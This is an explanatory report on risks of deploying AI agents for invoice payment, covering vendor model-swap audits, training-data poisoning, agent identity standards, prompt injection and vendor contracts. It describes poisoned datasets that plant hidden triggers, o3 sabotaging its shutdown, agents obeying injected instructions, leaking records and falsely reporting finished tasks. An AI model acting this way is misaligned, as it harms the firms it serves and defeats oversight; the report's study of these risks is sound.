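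No single answer gives the swap away, because a model rarely answers the same question in the same words twice. An auditor therefore compares samples. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the claimed model, puts the same questions to the copy and to the vendor, and calculates

D = (average similarity between two answers from the copy) + (average similarity between two answers from the vendor) − 2 × (average similarity between one answer from each).

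D should be close to zero if both sets of answers come from the same model. It rises if the vendor is using another model, because answers from different sources then resemble each other less than answers from the same source. One established version measures similarity by counting the positions at which two texts match.

The difficulty is that honest vendors also change the answers. They adjust the temperature, a setting for how much chance enters into the choice of each word, they penalise repetition, and they add standing instructions of their own, usually without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated the similarity test and another older test to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, neither ever detected a vendor that swapped one answer in ten. (The company was comparing them with a product of its own research, and had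 adapted both.)

The company's method relies on the fact that a change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few that stand out. The auditor uses the genuine copy to calculate how improbable each of the vendor's answers is, and turns this into a score:

z = (surprise of the answer − surprise the model would expect) / standard deviation.

Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the words. The auditor finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores centre on zero, which accounts for most of the effect of honest settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the vendor if there are more of these than honest configurations of the model normally produce.

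The researchers tested this on real answers from 26 services that they had classed as honest, and it wrongly flagged each service in at most 6.9% of audits. To measure detection, they mixed answers from cheaper models into answers from the claimed one. These are the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with 200 requests like those an ordinary user would send.

| Substitute | Detected when 5% of answers are swapped | 10% | 25% |
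|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another developer (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family (Qwen3.8-Flash) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| The previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is worrying because the same older model was fairly easy to detect from one source and almost undetectable from another, and doubling the number of requests did not help at a swap rate of 10%. The test did well elsewhere, with a median detection rate of 99% for a 10% swap across 16 combinations of models and request types. An audit takes a few minutes of computing and costs less than 16 cents in API fees, which is trivial compared with the money at stake. But the mixtures were artificial, so the results do not show how many vendors substitute models.

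A larger obstacle for most deployers is that the auditor needs the claimed model's weights. A firm that rents a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, cannot run a genuine copy for comparison. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that checks are stronger when the vendor reveals the model's probabilities for each word, but a dishonest vendor could withhold them. It also considers vendors that evade known test questions. A firm should therefore audit its vendor with questions that look like its everyday work, as it does when it tests an agent.

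A firm is worse off still if a vendor sells an "invoice agent" under its own brand without disclosing the base model. The firm then has no claim about the model to check and cannot look up the developer's test results. It can still test the product on its own invoices, but it should treat the product as it would a job applicant who declines to name any former employer.

### Clean origins and bad behaviour

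Even if the firm knew exactly which model it had and which datasets went into it, it would not know how the model is disposed to act, because people can hide harmful training data among harmless-looking examples.

Screening the data can fail as a defence if the screener looks at each dataset separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a dataset can be harmless alone and harmful in combination with another. They instructed a small model to speak only German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered everyday questions in German 72% of the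 time if the name Michael appeared, and never if it did not.

Clarke and colleagues suggest why clean data strengthens the poison's effect instead of diluting it. In the 5,000 lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects and links German mainly to the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the explanation for the German. The effect vanished when the researchers removed the names from all the examples, and training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not produce it.

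They also tried this with worse behaviour than speaking German, using training examples in which an assistant games the way its work is graded, together with an instruction that invites this. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training set was clean examples, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at about 4.5%, so a tester who used only ordinary instructions would not have noticed the problem.

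These experiments used two small language models and data that the researchers constructed for the purpose. Nobody has shown the same effect in a large commercial model. But the effect matters for provenance even if it is rare. An auditor could examine both sets of number lists, train a test model on the suspicious one, find nothing wrong, and approve both. The bill of materials would then be accurate, but the finished model would still have a hidden trigger.

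Larger models and training sets give little protection. Souly and others found, in earlier work that Clarke and colleagues cite, that about 250 poisoned documents could plant such a trigger in models of very different sizes, however much clean data surrounded them. A summary of the training data would not reveal 250 documents, so a deployer has to rely on tests of the finished model, which may never include the trigger. Clarke and colleagues propose removing the marks that distinguish one source of data from another before the sources are mixed, but have not yet tested this.

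An employer faces a milder form of the same problem, since a spotless CV does not prove honesty. But a long career in positions of trust is evidence of a clerk's honesty, because the clerk had chances to steal and apparently did not. A list of training data, like a list of the books someone has read, contains no such evidence.

### A worker that the vendor can change

A model's developer continues to train new versions after a firm has started using the model, and so keeps some control over it, whereas a clerk's past is already fixed when the firm hires the clerk. In 2026, two American courts had to decide whether this control made a supplier dangerous.

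The case began when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the Department designated the company a supply chain risk, and gave as one reason that Anthropic could change the model's weights and its built-in restrictions. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Department had relied on two laws.

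In August, Anthropic won in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concluded that the Department had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The order accepted as undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic must train a new one to replace it. Cloud companies and the Department test any replacement before it goes into service, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

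On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply to the point about deployed models, that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." It will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today." Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes his majority opinion, which held that the Department "reasonably feared" that the company might redesign Claude to prevent uses the Department considered authorised. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good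 intentions, but held that the law does not require a bad motive.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and sabotage and that Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

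The two decisions are compatible, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law that applied there. Another reason is that the California court considered the copy the Department already had, which Anthropic could not touch, while the appeals court considered the copies the Department would need next. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

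The appeals court's reasoning about control would apply to almost any developer, since all of them train new versions. The illustrative firm is more exposed than the Department if it rents its model through an API, because the vendor can then replace the model without sending the firm anything to inspect. A vendor can also alter an agent's behaviour without changing the model. According to the California order, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that watch for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used that version in 2025, and some of its requests were refused until Anthropic and its partners resolved the matter. An accounts department could face similar refusals on the last day of the quarter.

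### Fixing the version

The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the firm's software requests one exact version of a model rather than the newest one. The firm then keeps the version it has tested until it chooses to switch. But pinning also keeps that version's faults, so a firm that pinned Mythos 5 would have missed the far better-behaved Mythos 5.1.

Pinning normally lasts only until the vendor retires the version, so the firm also needs enough notice of changes to run its own tests. If it wants its 3,700 clean trials and runs them on live invoices, at 200 a day with a person releasing the money, they take almost four working weeks. With only two weeks' notice, it would have to use an untested agent or go without one. The notice should also cover changes to safeguards and standing instructions, since these can alter how a pinned model behaves.

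With a rented model, both protections depend on the vendor's promise, and a firm that cannot run a genuine copy has little means of detecting a breach. A firm that hosts a signed open-weight model does not need the promise, because it can check the files itself and they change only when it changes them. But if that model has a fault, the firm has to find, test and install the corrected version, and until then every copy will keep paying invoices with the fault.

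## Identifying an agent and the party it acts for

A firm that hosts a signed model can prove which model it runs, but ten agents may be running that same model. When a payment goes to the wrong account, the firm also has to find out which agent made it and on whose authority. If a clerk had made the payment, the firm could learn both from the name on the login.

Software has no such fixed link between a worker and a name. The firm can copy an agent in seconds, and each copy can start sub-agents that do part of its work and then shut down. The vendor can move the agent to another model overnight. If the firm gave the agent the old clerk's login, the payment records show the clerk's name, even though the clerk never saw the invoice.

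### What counts as one agent

Suppose the example firm runs ten copies of its invoice agent through one login at the end of the quarter, and each copy starts three sub-agents to check suppliers' details. The firm has one agent if it counts logins, ten if it counts copies, and forty if it also counts sub-agents.

| Unit | Number of agents | Difficulty when a payment goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | Many other firms use the same model |
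| The running copy | 40 | Most copies have shut down before anyone investigates |
| The account | 1 | The records do not distinguish the 40 copies from one another, or from the clerk |
| The owner | 1 | The firm knows who must answer for the payment, but not which copy to stop |

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must know which customer is behind a transaction. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as actors with their own goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the agents themselves.

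Even thin identity is hard to achieve, as the article's opening story shows. In 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out cheap open-weight agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Nobody admits to running the version of Claude recorded in the logs, and the open-weight agents no longer exist. Honest mistakes or deliberate concealment could produce this confusion. Anyone who builds or uses agents risks liability and so has a reason to make them hard to trace. Arbel and colleagues add that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

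Arbel and colleagues also want thick identity because the human principal may be abroad, insolvent or unable to watch every decision. When a shop employee kills someone, the law can punish the employee as well as the shop, since the employee was best placed to prevent the death. They would treat AI agents similarly. They argue that a system that pursues goals will change its behaviour if a penalty makes those goals harder to reach, whether or not it is conscious.

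A penalty deters only if it falls on the right target. A court that always blames Anna for what she or her identical twin, Betty, does will not deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about Anna. It will not deter either twin if they share every goal and don't mind which of them achieves it. The law should therefore treat a group of AI copies as one agent if they share goals, and as several if they don't.

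Nobody can reliably tell which is the case. A group may mix models from several developers, and an agent's model, instructions and memory can change until little of the original remains. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy, which suggests that some models take copies of themselves into account.

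### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Humans would own it and disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

When owners set up an A-corp, they would give a managing agent a secret cryptographic key. The manager could use the key to sign contracts, spend the A-corp's money, and issue limited tokens to other agents, such as one that lets an agent inspect settings or one that lets it spend up to 100 dollars. The law would attribute any act with a valid signature to the A-corp. The A-corp could not escape responsibility by arguing that a sub-agent had gone beyond its job, as the plumbing company did when its apprentice caused a crash on the drive home.

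A public registry would list each A-corp, its owners and the public keys that anyone could use to check its signatures. It could also list what each agent may do, such as commit the A-corp to at most $10,000 until a certain date. A supplier's software could check all this in milliseconds before accepting an order. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in a similar way, billions of times a day.

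The A-corp provides thin identity because every signed act can be traced to an entity with a known owner. Owners would normally lose no more than they invested, but courts could reach their other assets in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A managing agent told to book a flight to Istanbul would not give full control to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen, because the copy might spend the money on the wrong ticket. It could still let the copy compare taxi prices. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money, and those that survived would tend to act like a single agent with consistent goals. Such an A-corp would take care to avoid paying damages, which would reduce its resources.

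The case for thin identity is much stronger than the case for thick identity. Thin identity relies on cryptography that banks and websites use every day, and Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed partly by software. The case for thick identity depends on a prediction about a market that does not exist. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but this does not show that groups of agents would organise themselves over years. They also concede that an owner whose aims differ from the agent's might take the money out and close the A-corp. An agent that expects this has less reason to protect the A-corp's money.

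Another worry is that A-corps would give resources to agents that behave well only until they are powerful enough to misbehave. Arbel and colleagues reply that such agents would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and seize what an A-corp owns. Seizure helps when the A-corp's assets can cover the harm, but the threat of losing a thousand dollars would do little to deter an agent from causing a billion dollars of damage.

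The firm in the example is already a legal person with assets and an address, so it would gain little from an A-corp. If it put its invoice agent into an A-corp with $50,000, a supplier with a claim above that amount might recover less than it would from the firm. The proposal is more useful where nobody can tell who is behind an agent.

Some owners would register voluntarily, because lenders and suppliers prefer to deal with parties they can trace. Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with its owner, and an agent can present forged credentials to avoid responsibility. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Even honest merchants may skip the check, because it costs money and skipping it lets them plead ignorance later.

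Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to register before taking economically significant actions, and would require businesses to check that they had. A business that didn't check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. Lawmakers could start with fields such as finance and healthcare, and a requirement limited to those fields would probably still cover an agent that pays invoices.

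*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a registry, but without making agents part of a new legal person. The registry would record each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. This smaller legal change would still provide thin identity. The paper criticizes current technical protocols because they can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone had validly granted the permission.

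### Passing authority from one agent to another

The illustrative firm can trace its own agents without waiting for a new law. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists existing standards that could be adapted for this purpose. The concept paper is from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security guidelines.

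Suppose a supplier sends the firm an invoice for 4,000 dollars. The invoice agent matches it to an order, then calls a second agent that handles communication with the bank. The firm could use three standards to record who authorised what:

- SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running software, so each copy of the invoice agent gets a credential of its own.
- OpenID Connect confirms who a user is, in this case the accounts manager who puts the agent to work.
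- OAuth issues tokens that give a program limited access to a service without the user's password.

The manager's authority then passes down the chain, and each token permits less than the one before it.

| Holder | What it may do | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts manager | Authorise the invoice agent to pay suppliers | When the manager logs out |
| Invoice agent | Pay registered suppliers up to 10,000 dollars per invoice | After one hour |
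| Bank agent | Pay this supplier 4,000 dollars, once | After ten minutes |

The bank's software checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether the payment matches the token's terms. If the bank agent tries to send 40,000 dollars, the bank refuses. The bank should also make the agent prove that it holds a secret key linked to the token, which the DPoP standard allows. Otherwise, anyone who steals the token can use it.

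Each step leaves an entry in a log. If the payment turns out to be wrong, an investigator can follow the entries from the bank agent to the invoice agent and then to the manager. The investigator can do this even if both agents shut down months ago, and without deciding whether they were one agent or two.

The firm also needs a way to revoke permission. If the manager notices a problem, the firm can cancel the invoice agent's credential so that it gets no new tokens. However, a bank that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept an existing token until it runs out. At the firm's normal pace, an hour covers 25 payments, worth 100,000 dollars, whereas a token that lasted a year would cover 200 million. (A thief could work faster than the normal pace, so the short life of a token only reduces the risk.)

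Passing authority from one agent to another is the least developed part. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* says that ways to do this along a chain of agents, while narrowing the authority at each step, are still being explored in specifications such as Transaction Tokens. The chain also breaks if the bank does not accept tokens from the firm's system.

This does not yet matter for many organisations. The same post describes people who share their own passwords with agents or give them API keys, which are codes that let any holder use a service and often stay valid for a long time. Developers often leave these keys in configuration files and logs where others can find them. In the illustrative firm, a borrowed password would let the clerk deny having made a payment, and the firm could not easily prove otherwise.

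### Adoption inside the firm and at the bank

NIST's concept paper consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last for one task or longer. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to keep a log that nobody can alter, and how to link an action to human approval. They also ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. A clerk's employer seldom has this problem, because the steps in paying an invoice are well known, but an agent may find a new way to pay one.

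The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session held on 10 November. At that point, nine months after the paper, NIST still called its demonstration project "planned", but it had made progress on some parts. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that NIST completed guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse, including how to issue, verify and revoke them (NIST, 2026). In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agent identity.

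Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that US government agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that the identity infrastructure that agents depend on is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

A private firm can still buy much of what it needs. Microsoft sells an identity service for agents called Entra Agent ID, and NIST reports that many other vendors are building registries and tools for delegating access. These products work best inside one organisation, which controls both the agents and the systems they use. The firm's bank is a separate organisation. Booth and colleagues do not cover agents from untrusted outside sources, which they leave for possible later work.

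To a bank, an agent that logs in with a customer's password may look like the customer or like a criminal's bot. Blocking every automated login keeps out some thieves but also the illustrative firm's agent. If the bank lets the agent in, it may later have to work out whether the customer wanted a disputed payment or the agent exceeded its authority. According to Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, the two coalitions therefore want durable logs that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did. An employee will have to release the payments unless the bank offers a connection that accepts delegated tokens.

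Card networks have gone further, because online shops face the same difficulty. In 2025 Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which has agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from malicious bots, and Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which gives agents special payment tokens. Both are mainly for card purchases, whereas firms pay many supplier invoices by bank transfer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless login, is working on more general credentials that tie a consumer's agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as early-stage.

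### When a genuine agent follows the wrong person

Even a perfect chain of tokens cannot show that an agent understood its instructions or took them from the right person. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where an agent will read them, so that the agent follows them instead of its principal's. A fraudster might send the firm an invoice with a line in tiny white type stating that the supplier has changed banks and the manager has approved the new account.

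If the invoice agent believes this, it will request a token to pay the fraudster. The agent's credential is genuine, the payment is within its limit and the log correctly shows which agent asked for it. The narrower token for the bank agent gives no protection, because the deceived invoice agent chose the account number. To prevent this, the firm would have to take account numbers from a list that the agent cannot edit. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, similarly says that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments and still look legitimate in the logs.

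Forged letters and emails fool human clerks too, but a clerk can usually tell a supplier's letter from a boss's order. A language model processes both as text in the same input. Cheong and colleagues add that an agent cannot cryptographically verify who its legitimate user is. Developers train models to prioritize some instructions over others, but deployed agents still fail at this.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes eleven cases from a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers used agents normally or tried to manipulate them. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, chat access and control of a computer. One case involved a spoofed display name, which is the label beside a chat message. Users can often change this label, so an agent that trusts it will take orders from anyone who copies the owner's name. The firm can prevent this particular trick by having its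 software check the sender's account before the message reaches the agent.

Other cases involved no impostor. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that disclosed 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank accounts and medical records after someone other than its owner described a request as urgent. Another agent followed hostile instructions in a governance document that outsiders could edit, then attacked other agents, removed users and sent unauthorised emails. A third agent recognised that it should consult its owner before complying with an outsider's request for files, but complied anyway. Checking the outsider's identity would not have helped, because the agent already knew the request did not come from its owner.

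The study shows that these failures can happen with realistic tools, but it was exploratory and the researchers were looking for failures, so it does not show how often an accounts-payable agent would be deceived. Shapira and colleagues also found that several agents reported completing tasks when the system's state showed otherwise. The illustrative firm should therefore build its log from the payment system's and bank's records, not the agent's reports.

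SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity technology, argues that cryptographic records still help after a successful prompt injection because they trace every action to a responsible party. They do, but in the invoice fraud that party is the firm, which is the victim. To find the fraudster, the firm also needs to know which document changed the agent's behaviour. Booth and colleagues say NIST's planned project would include tracking the sources of the prompts and data that an agent uses.

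Verifying an agent's identity is roughly like checking a clerk's passport. It gives a supplier someone to pursue and lets the firm record mistakes under a name, although an owner may be able to abandon a name with a bad record and register another. It improves the agent's conduct only if owners take more care when others can trace them. If the log shows that the vendor's software caused a wrong payment, the firm knows whom to ask for compensation, but what it can recover depends largely on the contract it signed.

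## What vendor contracts promise and exclude

An AI agent cannot sign a contract, so the firm signs one with the vendor and can enforce only the promises the vendor makes in it.

The nearest human equivalent to an AI agent is a clerk from a staffing agency, because the firm contracts with a company and not with the worker. The firm can ask the agency to promise that the clerk will work with reasonable care, to replace an unsuitable clerk, to insure against theft and to cover claims arising from the clerk's mistakes. Agencies don't always agree, and some refuse responsibility for temporary staff who handle money, but the two sides are still bargaining over how the worker will behave. AI vendors mostly use software terms, under which the customer buys a tool and is responsible for what the customer does with it. Microsoft's *Supplementary terms of service for enterprise apps and agents*, for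 example, places an agent under the same subscription agreement as the customer's office software.

Microsoft also sells the work of human consultants, on different terms. According to SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, Microsoft promises that its consultants will do a professional job but makes no promises about the code, designs or advice they produce. The clause on AI agents that a customer builds with Microsoft's services promises neither professional work nor results, and makes the customer responsible for "the design, development and use" of the agents.

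### The terms that decide who pays

A warranty is a promise that a product or service will meet a stated standard. A disclaimer is a statement that the vendor promises nothing beyond what it has written down. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. A liability cap limits the total that one party can recover from the other. An exclusion of indirect loss rules out claims for knock-on harm, such as the profit a factory loses when an unpaid supplier stops deliveries.

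*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines how AI vendors combine these terms, using 14 public documents for nine coding tools, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub, as of February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and coded the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and wording that anticipates automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed.

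All nine vendors' terms give the user rights in whatever the tool produces and make the user responsible for checking that it is correct and lawful. Treude concludes that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, "collapsing 'delegation' into 'use'", no matter how many steps the agent took on its own. An employer is also responsible for what a clerk does, but the clerk owes the employer loyalty and care, and nobody owes those duties to the user of a coding agent.

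Some vendors go further and require users to protect them against losses or legal claims. Replit's users must "indemnify and hold Replit harmless from any loss or damage" resulting from their use of the platform. Cursor's users must defend its maker, Anysphere, against claims arising from unauthorised use, breaches of the law or content they submit. JetBrains asks for similar protection against claims about the tool's outputs as well as the user's inputs.

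Treude's study covers only published terms for coding tools, so it does not show what large customers negotiate privately or how courts would read the clauses. The terms also change quickly. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), GitHub switched to new AI terms on 5 March 2026, which was three weeks after Treude last consulted the old ones.

### Consumer terms and business terms

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which Treude quotes, cap the company's liability at the greater of 100 dollars and the fees the user paid in the previous six months. For a subscription of 20 dollars a month, the cap would be 120 dollars. The terms also make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include operating software and processing data on the user's behalf. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes OpenAI's consumer cap as the greater of 100 dollars and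 12 months' fees.

A business can end up under consumer terms by accident, because Anthropic applies those terms to its Claude Pro subscription even when an organisation uses it. If the illustrative firm's accounts manager connected a personal subscription to the invoice mailbox to save time, the firm could process 200 million dollars a year under a contract that pays out at most 120 dollars.

The standard business terms are better, but not by as much as one might expect given the sums at stake. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the agreement OpenAI offered business customers in May 2025.

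| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty of performance | None; services and outputs come "as is" | The services will match their documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" |
| Vendor's indemnity | Outsiders' intellectual property claims | Outsiders' intellectual property claims |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
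| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Indirect loss | Excluded | Excluded, except in cases such as gross negligence or a breach of the security terms |

OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which the 2025 agreement replaced, also capped liability at 12 months' fees, and ConductAtlas found the same cap in the version dated January 2026. Cohere, another developer, uses the same cap, according to ConductAtlas.

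The vendors' indemnities cover cases such as a publisher suing the customer because a model's output copied a book, but not a payment sent to the wrong account. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the customer loses the protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". It also loses the protection if it combined the output with another company's product, which an invoice agent connected to a bank and an accounting system may do routinely. OpenAI gives no indemnity for features it labels as beta.

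A customer that builds an application on OpenAI's models must in turn indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to that application. The liability cap does not apply to indemnities, so the customer's obligation has no upper limit, while OpenAI owes the customer at most a year's fees for an ordinary breach. Anthropic's customers give a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the data they supply and about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

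OpenAI updated its terms on 13 November 2026, and they now include a section on agents. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and must supervise it in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. The section also covers the accounts-payable job: "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." If an agent makes a payment by mistake, the customer must promptly raise it with the bank or payment provider.

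### What the firm would recover

Suppose the illustrative firm pays its vendor 60,000 dollars a year, and the agent makes the 150 wrong payments that 1,000 clean trials could not rule out. If nobody returns the money, the firm loses 600,000 dollars. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, the firm could recover at most 60,000 dollars from the vendor and would bear at least 90% of the loss.

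| Cap | Most the firm could recover | Least the firm would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months' fees | 30,000 dollars | 570,000 dollars (95%) |
| 12 months' fees | 60,000 dollars | 540,000 dollars (90%) |
| 3 years' fees | 180,000 dollars | 420,000 dollars (70%) |
| 10 years' fees | 600,000 dollars | Nothing |

The usual cap is based on fees the customer has already paid, so it protects a new customer least, when the agent is least proven. If the payments went wrong after three months, the firm would have paid only 15,000 dollars and would bear 97.5% of the loss. The cap also shrinks as AI gets cheaper, even though the invoices stay as large as before. A firm that built its own agent and paid a developer 10 cents an invoice would spend 5,000 dollars a year, so its cap would be less than 1% of the loss.

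Even 10% would be more than most of the fraud victims in ACFE's study got back, but the cap is only a maximum. To get any money under the contract, the firm first has to show that the vendor broke a promise.

Anthropic's standard terms disclaim any warranty that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free" and leave the customer to decide where a person should review them. An ordinary mistake, such as an agent misreading an account number, would therefore probably not put Anthropic in breach. The firm's claim would then fail regardless of the cap, and the firm would bear the full 600,000 dollars.

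OpenAI's warranty gives a customer slightly stronger grounds for a claim. If the documentation stated that an agent never pays a new bank account without approval, and the agent did so, the customer could argue that the service had not matched its documentation. OpenAI also refuses to guarantee that content will be accurate and makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses outputs, so the customer would need a specific statement that turned out to be false, rather than a general description of the agent's features.

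The firm would then have to show that its loss was direct. It would argue that a payment to the wrong account is the most direct loss an invoice agent can cause. The vendor could reply that it supplied only text, and that the loss followed from the firm's decision to use that text to make payments. The firm seems to have the better argument if it bought a product sold for paying invoices, and a weaker one if it bought general access to a model and built the agent itself. Anthropic's terms clearly exclude lost profits, lost business and the cost of buying substitute services. The firm therefore could not claim the wages of temporary clerks who took over while it repaired the agent, whereas a staffing agency that had promised a replacement worker would have had to send one.

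The firm might instead claim that the vendor was negligent, which doesn't depend on a promise in the contract. Anthropic's cap covers negligence too, even when the loss was foreseeable. Anthropic and OpenAI both apply their limits only as far as the law permits, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce such limits in cases of fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. OpenAI's agreement also lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A vendor that knew a new version was misdirecting payments and kept selling it without a warning might lose the cap's protection, but the firm would need the vendor's internal records to prove it.

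Customers may not learn for some time how well an "as is" clause protects the vendor of an agent, because both companies send disputes to binding arbitration, which is usually private. If the illustrative firm won, the next customer with the same complaint might never hear of it. Anthropic's customers must try to settle informally for up to 45 days before going to a single arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin.

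### Losing the worker

Staffing contracts also deal with what happens when a worker leaves or changes. Anthropic can end its business contract without giving a reason, with 30 days' notice. That gives the firm just enough time to run its 3,700 clean trials on a replacement, if the replacement is ready on the first day. Anthropic can also suspend the service immediately in some situations, such as an attack on its systems, and accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses.

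If an OpenAI update materially reduces what its services can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement. At 200 invoices a day, the firm could test the changed service on only 1,000 live invoices in that time. An update that left the features intact but caused the agent to make more errors might not trigger the notice.

### The vendors' case

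Vendors can reasonably argue that the customer controls much of the risk. The same model can draft a birthday message or release 200 payments a day. The model's vendor doesn't choose the task, set the payment limit or decide whether the agent may edit the list of suppliers' bank accounts. Microsoft makes a similar point in a warning about uses that could injure people. It says customers may put its technology to new uses, so they must judge whether their own use is safe. If vendors paid for every loss, a careless firm could give its agent unlimited access to its bank account and the vendor would have to cover the losses.

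Vendors also limit their liability because covering losses would raise their prices. Anthropic calls its limits "an essential basis of the bargain" with business customers, and tells consumers it would not offer the service on the same terms without them. If the illustrative firm had a one-in-ten chance each year of losing 600,000 dollars, its losses would average 60,000 dollars a year. A vendor that covered them would have to double its price to break even.

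Many customers could also lose money at once, because a fault in a model is in every copy. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers like the firm and earns 60 million dollars a year from them. If one faulty update cost each customer 600,000 dollars, their claims would come to 600 million dollars, or ten years of revenue. A smaller company that resells a developer's model would be worse off, since it could owe money to all its customers while its own claim against the developer was capped.

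These arguments justify limiting what vendors pay, but not making the customer responsible for everything. The customer can restrict which accounts its agent may pay, but only the developer can retrain the model to distinguish a supplier's invoice from a manager's order. A vendor that pays little for such failures has less reason to prevent them, although it may still lose customers.

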